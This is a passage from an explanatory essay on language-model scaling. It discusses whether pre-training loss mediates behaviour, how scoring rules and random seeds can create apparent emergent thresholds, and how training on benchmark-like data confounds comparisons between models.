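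The value 2.2 means little outside these experiments, because loss per token depends on the text and on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer's tokens average four bytes and another's average three, a model with a loss of 2.2 per token using the first predicts text as well as a model with a loss of 1.65 using the second. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per byte, but a difference in training text is harder to correct for.

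Results from other models give some support. Du and colleagues read the losses and scores of four LLaMA models off published graphs. Most of the points fell on shared curves, except those from the start of the largest model's run, a mismatch they suspect comes from smoothing in the original graphs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several strategies for stretching limited data and finds that runs of all sizes and strategies fall on one curve. For GSM8K and two other hard tests, however, it measures the model's loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, which was close to chance. On those tests it shows that one loss predicts another, which is easier than predicting when a model will start to get the answers right.

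### The screening-off test

Philosophers have a name for the pattern Du and colleagues found. Air pressure *screens off* a barometer from the weather: once a forecaster knows the pressure, the reading adds nothing. The loss L screens off parameters and tokens from a behaviour Y if

P(Y | L, N, D) = P(Y | L).

In words, once we know a model's loss, knowing its size or how long it was trained doesn't improve our prediction of what it can do. If that holds when the text and the rest of the recipe are fixed, it suggests that size and training length affect behaviour only through the loss, or through whatever the loss is tracking. A large model trained briefly and a small model trained for a long time would then behave alike at equal loss.

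Comparing models of different sizes at equal loss isolates the effect of size only if the models share a corpus. If a small model from one laboratory has the same loss as a large one from another, the small model must have had some other advantage, perhaps cleaner text. If cleaner text also improves the behaviour directly, the small model will score higher, and larger size will seem to harm the behaviour. Even if data quality and size are unrelated across all models, selecting models with the same loss makes them related. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models on the same data mixture.

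Their result doesn't rule out direct effects that cancel. With the recipe fixed, N and D determine the loss apart from chance, so the only way to hold the loss constant is to trade parameters for tokens. If parameters and tokens each had a direct benefit beyond the loss, the gain from having more of one might offset the harm from having less of the other. Such cancellation on 12 different tests would be quite a coincidence, so I think the direct effects are more likely small or absent, at least for these tests and this range of sizes.

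### Equal loss, different behaviour

Two years earlier, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, had found that models with the same loss can differ in ability. They generated text from known rules, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in hidden words, rather than predict the next one, until they nearly reached that loss. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to recover facts about the text. At almost the same loss, larger models did better by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three kinds of text.

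They also produced models of the same size with almost the same loss but different abilities. On one task, the probe scored 89.9% using a normally trained network with a loss of 3.204. It scored only 83.1% using a network with a loss of 3.206, which they had trained to predict equally well but represent the text badly. A look-up table of the exactly correct probabilities had the best possible loss, 3.196, but the worst probe score, 71.2%.

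Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models to flatter solutions, meaning ones where the loss changes less when the parameters shift slightly. Training keeps shifting the parameters after the loss has stopped falling, and they prove that under certain assumptions this moves a model towards flatter solutions. A larger network can reproduce any smaller one, for instance by setting its extra parameters to zero, so its flattest possible solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's. In their experiments, larger models were flatter and scored higher.

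These results refute the general claim that models with equal loss have equal abilities. They don't conflict with Du and colleagues' measurements, which come from ordinary language models that were still far from the lowest possible loss and were tested by prompting them with questions. When every model is close to the minimum, their losses are nearly equal, so any remaining differences between them must appear in other measurements.

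Changing the training text breaks the link in ordinary models too. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The relation follows a curve of the form

L_test ≈ K × (L_general − E_general)^κ + E_test,

where K and κ are fitted constants and each E is the lowest loss that such a model could reach on that text. Using more than 6,000 saved copies of models, they changed parts of the recipe and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. Changes in model size, context length and common optimizer settings left them on it. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, made little difference. New training text moved the models to a different curve.

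Their models with about 420 million parameters, compared after about 8 billion tokens, show how much the text matters:

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
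| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4, two collections of web text, have the same average loss on general text, but their loss on the test answers differs by 0.74. More than four-fifths of that gap comes from MMLU, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which test is used. The models trained on the Pile predict general text best but still do worse on the answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. This supports adding a direct arrow from data composition to behaviour in the causal graph, while the results for model size provide no evidence for one from N.

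Architecture can matter in less common designs. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a network of 64 layers with one of 256 layers half as wide, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The number of parameters in a transformer's layers grows roughly with depth times width squared, so the two networks are about the same size. The wider network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the tests.

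An unusual optimizer can matter as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, designed one to favour parameter settings that are close to the best setting for each source of text, instead of settling for a compromise far from all of them. In a simplified model with K sources, they show that the expected loss on a new task is

C_train + (a/K) × σ²,

where C_train is the expected training loss, a measures how sharply the loss rises away from a best setting, and σ² measures how far apart the sources' best settings are. Two models can therefore have the same training loss and different losses on a new task. For a model with 3 billion parameters, they report nearly the same pre-training loss as with a standard optimizer and a 15% improvement on GSM8K. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tested only common optimizer settings, and they allowed that a new training method might change the relation.

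### When a worse loss gives a better model

A model with lower loss can even perform worse after further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. In one series, they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, so N, D and C were all fixed. They then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems.

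| Weight decay | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on five tests before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual default) | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

Before fine-tuning, the model with the lowest loss was also the most accurate. After fine-tuning on the reasoning problems, the other two models did noticeably better, and the one with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. A developer who chose among these three by loss would have picked the worst starting point for fine-tuning.

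Han and colleagues changed only the weight decay within this series, so the difference in results is good evidence of a causal effect. They are more cautious about why it happens. Models trained with stronger weight decay had internal representations that a linear probe could read more easily, but Han and colleagues didn't change the representations separately to test whether they caused the difference. They also trained only a few models in this series, none of them large by current standards.

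The experiment helps reconcile the other findings. Loss was a good basis for ranking these models by what they could already do, which Du and colleagues measured by prompting, but a poor one for ranking them by how much they would gain from more training. Whether size adds predictive information once loss is known may depend on which of these a researcher means by an ability.

### Is loss a cause of behaviour?

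In the previous section's causal graph, the loss was a mediator, with an arrow to the behaviour. If the loss itself produced the behaviour, how a developer lowered the loss shouldn't matter. The look-up table and the weight-decay experiment show that it does matter, at least for probes and fine-tuning.

Nobody can intervene on the loss directly, because training has no setting for it. A developer can stop a run when the loss reaches 2.2, but that is an intervention on the number of tokens. The developer could also reach 2.2 by changing the parameter count, the text or the optimizer. The instruction "lower the loss to 2.2" is therefore as ambiguous as "raise the compute". Within one recipe, the ambiguity matters little if Du and colleagues are right that models with the same loss get the same scores, whether they reached it through parameter count or number of tokens.

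Part of the link between loss and behaviour isn't causal at all. Du and colleagues note that the probability a model gives to an answer y after a question x is

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x)),

where ℓ is the loss on that answer. A lower loss on the answer doesn't cause a higher probability of giving it; they are the same fact on two scales. The pre-training loss is an average over billions of tokens, few of which resemble any particular test question.

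A pupil's average mark is related to her chemistry mark in a similar way. In a school where everyone takes the same lessons, the average predicts the chemistry mark quite well, and studying longer raises both. But extra French lessons would raise the average without changing the chemistry mark. The training corpus corresponds to the lessons, so the prediction works among models trained on the same corpus but fails between models trained on different ones.

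When the text and the recipe are fixed, the pre-training loss is a good measure of a model's progress. In that setting, saying that size works "through" the loss is acceptable shorthand, although the cause is whatever the network has learned. When recipes differ, the loss is only a proxy for ability, and researchers have to check how good a proxy it is.

### Compute that a pre-training axis leaves out

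Developers now do a lot of training after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The estimate C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of pre-training tokens, leaves out the compute used in this later training, and a loss measured before reinforcement learning can't reflect its results.

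Post-training already had a large effect in 2022. Wei and colleagues mention InstructGPT, for which OpenAI combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rated a version with 1.3 billion parameters above much larger models on a broad range of uses. A plot against parameters or pre-training compute would show a small model performing unusually well, but not the additional training that explains why.

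Adding up the compute from every stage of training doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind AI models, concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI released GPT-5 later and as the more capable model. OpenAI hasn't published either figure. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute, much as Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with fewer parameters. A unit of compute may raise a given test score more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so the same total could produce different scores depending on how it is split between them.

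A horizontal axis showing training compute, parameter count or dataset size leaves out inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer. Inference compute grows with the number of tokens the model writes, so a 2,000-token solution takes about a hundred times as much as a 20-token answer. Wei and colleagues report that writing out intermediate steps began to help fine-tuned LaMDA models with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. GPT-3, answering directly, needed 175 billion parameters to show any ability to add four- and five-digit numbers. Fine-tuning accounts for some of that difference, but a model that writes down its carried digits also has an easier task at each step.

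Developers can also sample many answers to one question. Han and colleagues scored their models on a single answer, on the majority answer among sixteen, and on whether any of the sixteen was correct. The same trained model can get a different score under each method, and a plot of scores against training compute doesn't show which method the researcher used.

A model's score can also depend on the harness, the software that presents the test and passes the model's responses back. Suppose a trained model scores 60% on a set of interactive puzzles with a plain harness, and 95% on the same puzzles with a harness that also manages what the model keeps in its working context.

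Parameter count, training tokens, training compute and pre-training loss are the same in both tests of this invented case, so none of them can explain the 35-point gap. With any of them on the horizontal axis, the two scores would lie on one vertical line. The gap can't be attributed to inference compute alone either, because the harnesses also manage the model's context differently. To learn about training scale by comparing this model with a smaller one, the researcher would have to run both with the same harness and the same inference budget.

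## Where a threshold can come from: the score, chance or the model's capacity

A logarithmic axis exaggerates the jump in three-digit addition between GPT-3's two largest versions. Three other things may also help explain the jump, and size plays a different role in each. OpenAI gave no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so the scoring may have hidden earlier progress. It also published only one training run per size, so the smaller model may have done worse by chance. Or a network of that size may have been unable to learn addition from that text at all.

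### When more becomes different

People who call an ability emergent usually mean that the larger model does something of a new kind, not just more of what the smaller one did. The idea comes from Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972), which argued against fellow physicists who thought that only the search for elementary laws was fundamental research. Anderson agreed that everything obeys those laws, but denied that anyone could work out from them how large systems behave.

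His main example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does this a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it turning inside out at a measurable rate, though in theory it should eventually. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns inside out, so a left-handed one stays left-handed.

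Permanent handedness is a new kind of property, but the flipping rate falls gradually along the series, and the point at which a molecule counts as permanently handed depends partly on how long one observes it. Anderson adds that mathematically sharp changes, such as phase transitions, exist only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Real objects come close to that limit without reaching it. The essay is therefore better evidence that new kinds of properties can appear than that they appear suddenly. The molecules in his series also contain different atoms, so size is not the only thing that changes.

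Anderson closes with an old story in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says that the rich are different and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money. Much of the argument about emergence is also about whether a difference in quantity makes a difference in kind.

One extra parameter never turns a model that can't add into one that can, so any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. This does no harm if hundreds of models all score either below 10% or above 80%, because pass marks of 20% and 50% then sort them the same way. Such a gap in the scores is one reason to speak of a difference in kind, and a change of method is another. A network that has memorized common sums may pass a test with short numbers, but only a network that carries digits correctly can add numbers longer than any it trained on.

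### How marking can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported thresholds come from the way researchers mark the answers. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly as parameter count grows:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative.

The probability given to the correct token is therefore

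p = exp(−(N/c)^α).

It rises smoothly towards 1. Exact match, the usual marking rule for arithmetic, gives a point only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy ≈ p^L.

A more lenient rule, token edit distance, counts the tokens that would have to change to correct the answer. Its average is about L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

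| Probability that each token is right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 5-token answer | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Exact match, 50-token answer | 0.001% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 60.5% | 95% |
| Average number of wrong tokens out of 50 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When the probability p of getting each token right rises from 0.90 to 0.99, exact match on 50-token answers rises from 0.5% to about 60%, while the average number of errors falls from 5 to 0.5. A model gets half its answers of length L right when p = 0.5^(1/L), which is 0.87 for 5 tokens and 0.986 for 50. The threshold therefore comes later for longer answers, even if nothing sudden happens inside any model.

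GPT-3's rise from about 10% to 80% on three-digit addition is a rough example. If a correct sum required three independently correct digits, those scores would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 46% and 93%. Scoring by exact match would then have turned a doubling of per-digit accuracy into an eightfold rise. The real figures will differ, because GPT-3's tokens aren't single digits and its errors aren't independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false in general and use it only as an approximation.

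Multiple-choice tests need a different argument, since the answer is a single choice. The usual rule gives one point if the model puts the most probability on the right option. If there are two options and the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, only moves from 0.26 to 0.24. The score on a whole test can jump this way only if the right option overtakes the wrong ones on many questions at about the same model size. If this happens at different sizes for different questions, the average will improve gradually under either rule.

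### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest models got some answers right. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, consistent with p^L.

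They then turned to BIG-Bench. To search for jumps automatically, they used a measure from BIG-Bench's creators: the range of the scores divided by the typical step between one model size and the next, or more precisely

(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps),

with a minus sign if the scores go down. Suppose five models score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Every step is 20, so the result is 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80, the median step is 1 and the result is 80.

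BIG-Bench has 39 preferred scoring rules, and signs of emergence appeared under at most five of them. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under two rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage depends partly on how often researchers use those rules, because many claimed abilities will appear under a popular rule whether or not the rule creates them. Rescoring is better evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score for tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared.

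Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They used one set of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on each character, but their scores jumped when they had to get every character in a sequence right to earn a point.

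Searching through many results can also turn up apparent thresholds that are due to chance. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, some 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which makes roughly 90,000 combinations. A few of these would look like sudden breakthroughs by accident.

The vision experiments show that a scoring method can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Testing that requires scoring the same answers in another way, which outsiders couldn't do for PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

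Their argument doesn't count against scale as a cause either. It assumes that loss falls as parameters increase. If adding parameters causes that fall, it also causes the rise in exact match, and the choice of score only determines how sudden the rise looks.

### Does a jump in the score matter anyway?

Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, wasn't persuaded. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he accepts that some jumps disappear under a score that gives partial credit, but points out that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any scheme for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

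He also objects that some tasks jump even under smooth scores. On a BIG-Bench task that asks for text in the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. In another of his examples, several scores that give partial credit all rise sharply at the same model size. Du and colleagues' threshold on MMLU also remained under continuous scores. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply, which the formula p^L can't produce while p keeps rising.

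Wei responds to the objection that a denser series of models would show a smooth curve by saying that developers don't have such a series. PaLM's sizes go up by a factor of about eight at a time. He argues that even a smooth curve would be flat up to some size and then rise, and that nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. This is a reasonable defence of emergence as unpredictability, which is half of the 2022 definition, but in making it Wei concedes that the change may be gradual.

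Boaz Barak takes a middle position in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period. He argues that many useful tasks are similar because they require a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest. In that case the threshold comes from the task, and it matters to anyone who needs the task done. Researchers often can't find the underlying quantity that improves smoothly, because they may not know how to divide a problem into steps until somebody has solved it.

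Schaeffer and colleagues, Wei and Barak can all be right about the same plot, because the right score depends on what you want to know. An engineer deciding whether to rely on a model needs the exact-match score, but finding out whether anything changed abruptly inside the models requires a score that doesn't jump when they improve gradually.

### How chance can create a jump

Even a smooth score can jump if the outcome of training depends on chance. The random seed sets the network's starting values and the order of its data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size to see how this affects scaling curves.

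Their main task was addition. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints that marked each digit's position. The test used 40-digit numbers, which a network could add only if it had learned to generalize beyond the lengths it trained on. In one series, the researchers gave every network six layers and varied the number of attention heads per layer from one to 12. (An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another.) In the other, they gave every network eight heads per layer and varied the number of layers from one to 12. They trained 200 networks of each size, varying only the seed.

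At many sizes, some networks solved a large share of the 40-digit problems, others solved almost none, and relatively few were in between. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% right. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, apart from a jump between two and three layers, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success between one size and the next.

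A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let q be the probability that a run succeeds, s the average score of successful runs and f the average score of failures. The average over all runs is then

q × s + (1 − q) × f.

Suppose s is 90 and f is 5 at every size, and that q rises in equal steps.

| Model size | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success, q | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
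| Average score over many runs | 22 | 39 | 56 | 73 |
| Most common score | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 |

The average rises by 17 points with each increase in size, while the most common score jumps from 5 to 90. A developer who can do only one run per size sees neither the average nor the most common score. In this example, 54% of such developers would find a clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes at every larger size. Of these, 43% would place the jump between the two middle sizes, and the rest would split equally between the other two gaps. Another 39% of all developers would see a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

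Zhao and colleagues found such differences in practice. They trained a second set of networks, with 250 runs per size, to count from one number to another. The networks trained on sequences of up to 30 and had to continue to 60. The curve across sizes jumped dramatically with one seed and was almost a straight line with another. The researchers could have published either one as the scaling curve for counting.

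They also checked whether exact match had created the clusters. For each answer, they took the loss on the token the network predicted worst, then averaged these losses over the test. This score is continuous, so a small change in the network's probabilities can't change it suddenly. The networks still formed two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this case, because successful and failed runs differ even on a score that doesn't mark answers right or wrong.

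The counting task may also explain some of the curves that go down before they go up. When the researchers held depth at four layers and made the networks wider, average accuracy fell over part of the range and then recovered. It fell because the probability of success dropped, even though the successful runs kept improving as width increased. A developer with one run per size might have mistaken the lower chance of success for a decline in how well wider networks could count.

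### Larger models and grammar

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's published model Qwen2.5. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole network further on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

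When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, nearly all the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, every model scored roughly 25% or better. The two clusters at 10% remained when the researchers scored the models by loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). But the distribution of the models' training loss had a single smooth peak, so models with similar training loss could have very different MMLU scores.

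On the 10% mixture, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored about as well as guessing or better. This seems to be an effect of parameter count, though training length may have contributed, because the larger models went through their data five times and the smaller ones only twice.

A model that guessed a letter for every question on a multiple-choice test would get about 25%, so the models that scored near zero weren't giving valid answers. The gap between the clusters mostly reflects how well the models followed the format, and is little evidence of a difference in their knowledge of law or chemistry. Since all 80 copies shared most of one pre-trained network, the experiment measures how chance affects relearning a skill. Chance may matter more or less when a model first learns the skill in a full pre-training run with trillions of tokens.

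A grammar experiment avoids the shared network, but it uses very small models and artificial English. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one give the same question. Both rules fit every question in the training set. The test used sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives nonsense. Always moving the main auxiliary scores 100% on this test, and always moving the first scores zero.

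Across 80 random seeds at each depth, the three-layer networks' scores clustered around 70%, which means they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently followed the other rule. Greater depth made the networks consistent, but which rule they followed depended on chance. This is a better example of a difference in kind than most in the emergence literature, since only the deeper networks consistently follow a rule. Scaling up also lowered the worst score.

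### The least a model needs

In the addition experiments, no network below a certain size could do the longer sums, whatever its random seed. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers in the series that varied depth, and at two heads per layer in the series that varied width. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. They had instead expected that some failing runs might first drift towards middling scores and then separate into a cluster of their own.

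The smallest network that succeeded was much smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained only one network of each size would probably have missed it and reported a threshold at a larger size, where success was becoming common. The same mistake might affect published thresholds for language models. A much smaller model could have learned an ability first seen at 175 billion parameters, but happened to train badly. Few developers repeat large runs, so there is little evidence either way.

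The counting networks show most clearly that capacity can matter. Nearly all the one-layer runs handled sequences of familiar lengths, but every one failed on sequences longer than those in training. Widening the networks added parameters but didn't help, because the networks lacked depth.

Even 200 failures in 200 training runs don't prove that success is impossible. If each run had a 1.5% chance of succeeding, all 200 would still fail about one time in 20. The failures also show only that the network didn't learn the task under a particular training procedure. With a better learning rate or different examples, it might have learned a solution that it could represent.

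Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study this difference between what a network can represent and what it will learn from a given mixture of data. In their simplified setting, a network of width N has room for N features, meaning patterns in the input that help it predict the right output. Training keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = π × λ,

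where π is the share of training examples that belong to the feature's task, and λ measures how much the feature helps on that task.

Suppose a common task supplies 92% of the examples and a rare one 8%, and each task's features have λ values of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.08, and three features of the common task rank above it, with utilities of 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10. The rare task therefore has a sharp threshold at four features, because a network learns nothing about it until there is room for a fourth. If the rare task's share rises to 25%, its best feature moves up to second place and the threshold falls to two. A network trained on the rare task alone would learn that feature even if it had room for only one.

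So a threshold in capacity can be real and still depend on the data. More of the same data may not help the smaller network. In Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, unlimited data would remove the term B/D^β but leave A/N^α, so a small enough model could never match the loss of a given larger one. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument but warn that the power law may not hold that far out. They also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, adding new tasks at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

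### What happens when researchers repeat real training runs

The best public evidence on full pre-training comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run used about 300 billion tokens from the same collection of documents. The seed changed the model's starting values and which texts went into each batch, the group of texts the model processes in one step.

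The results were much steadier than the addition experiments might suggest. Larger models did better on the easier tests, and runs of the same size had similar accuracy. Only two of the 50 runs were abnormal, both at 410 million parameters and with sudden spikes in their training loss. On harder tests, such as one of logical reasoning, models of every size scored at about chance level, so those tests provide no evidence about thresholds.

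However, two models of the same size could get about the same number of questions right while disagreeing on many of them. The researchers compared individual answers on two science tests using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5 between models trained with different seeds.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested much narrower skills in the same 50 models. In one task, the model sees a sequence in which 1 is followed some way later by 9, then sees the start of the sequence again and has to produce the 9 at the right point. At the smaller sizes, models trained with some random seeds learned this and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the models learned it with all ten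 seeds. The probability of the correct token rose suddenly during training, and on average this happened earlier in larger models.

Ten successes in ten runs are only limited evidence that a model size is reliable, because a size at which just three-quarters of runs succeed would still produce ten in a row about 6% of the time. The tasks are also elementary and the largest model is less than 1/400 the size of GPT-3, so the pattern may not hold for harder skills or larger networks.

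Averaging probably explains why the same runs can look steady on benchmarks and erratic on single skills. If a test draws on 100 skills, and a run learns each one independently with a probability of one half, the typical run will learn about 50, give or take five. Two runs can have almost the same total and still differ on about half of the skills. If the skills tend to appear or fail together, the totals will vary more.

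Other repeated runs were consistent on some measures but not on others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) includes models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, with eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting values changed, although a few measures, such as perplexity on Wikipedia, were fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports an experiment on whether brief training on artificial sequences before ordinary text helps a model. Average scores for three seeds were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the benefit on the average score was between 1.7 and 1.9 points for every seed. But on a grammar test the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher with a single run could have reported either harm or benefit.

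Size may reduce the role of chance. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Among larger models, these predictions diverged during training and later grew more alike again, while those of smaller models never reconverged. The researchers suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. Scale would then affect how much results vary between seeds, which a plot with one run per size can't show.

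### Causes that raise the odds

If two runs of the same size can end with different abilities, size doesn't determine whether a model has the ability. It can still be a cause. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. The causal claim is that smoking raises the probability. For a model, the corresponding claim is

P(ability | do(N = large)) > P(ability | do(N = small)),

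with the rest of the training recipe fixed and the seed left to chance. The treatment effect that König and colleagues define already takes this form, since it compares averages over random variation in training. In Mackie's terms, the seed is one of the conditions that have to combine with size. A six-layer network is enough to learn the right rule for questions with some seeds but not with others.

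This means we can't be certain that a particular large model succeeded because of its size. In the table's invented example, the smallest models succeed 20% of the time and the largest 80%. When a large model succeeds, we can't check how the same run would have gone in a smaller network. Zhao and colleagues note that one seed number gives unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes, so no particular small run is the counterpart of the large one. We can say at most that a new run at the smallest size would have had an 80% chance of failing. That is good evidence that size was a cause of the success, but the large model also needed some luck.

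Greater size can also lower the odds of a successful run, as it did for the counting networks over part of the range of widths. The training recipe can change the odds too, even when the number of parameters stays the same. In the Qwen experiment, increasing the share of MMLU data from 5% to 10% made more runs succeed at a fixed size. Someone who had varied only the data would have drawn a curve much like an emergence plot, and would have had as much reason to call the data the cause as others have to call size the cause.

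### Why steepness is poor evidence of a cause

The shape of a curve doesn't show whether scale matters, though people on both sides of the debate sometimes write as if a sharp threshold would show that it does and a smooth curve would show that it doesn't. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for parameters is smooth across the whole range they tested, yet it is also one of the better-supported causal claims, because the researchers set the model sizes themselves and trained the models on the same text.

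A sharp relation, on the other hand, can be entirely spurious. Suppose a laboratory puts worked arithmetic problems into the training text of every model above 10^23 FLOP and of none below, and that these problems alone are enough to teach a model of any size in the series to add. Performance on addition would jump at 10^23 FLOP, even under a continuous score and with every seed, so all the checks in this section would confirm that the threshold was real. Yet compute would have had no effect on addition, since a small model trained on the same problems would do just as well.

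The confounder can produce a sudden jump in the score even if it changes gradually. If data quality improved a little with each larger model, that alone might raise p from 0.90 to 0.99, and exact match on a 50-token answer would rise from 0.5% to 60%.

A sharp relation can also be causal, as the addition networks show. Zhao and colleagues chose the depth of each network, kept the data and width the same, and trained 200 runs on either side of the jump between two and three layers. Depth is a convincing cause of the jump because they controlled everything else.

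## What else changes when models get bigger

Developers rarely change a model's size while leaving everything else alone, as Zhao and colleagues did. A bigger model usually comes out later than the smaller one, and its developers train it on different text, knowing which tests reviewers will run. The invented laboratory that adds worked arithmetic problems to the training text of its largest models is a simplified example of something that happens in practice.

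From late 2023, developers began to describe in their technical reports how they prepared models for the kinds of tasks used in benchmarks. Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo were pre-trained partly on instruction data, meaning tasks written out with their answers. Stability AI rewrote some of the pre-training text for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 after extensive trials on benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls all of these practices "training on the test task". They need not involve any of the test's own questions.

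If coaching spread during the same years that training compute grew, it is a confounder and explains part of the bigger models' higher scores.

### Old and new models at equal compute

To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models, which are models without any later fine-tuning. They ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and all had a published token count, from which training compute follows. The researchers divided the models at November 2023 and fitted this formula to their scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

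A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

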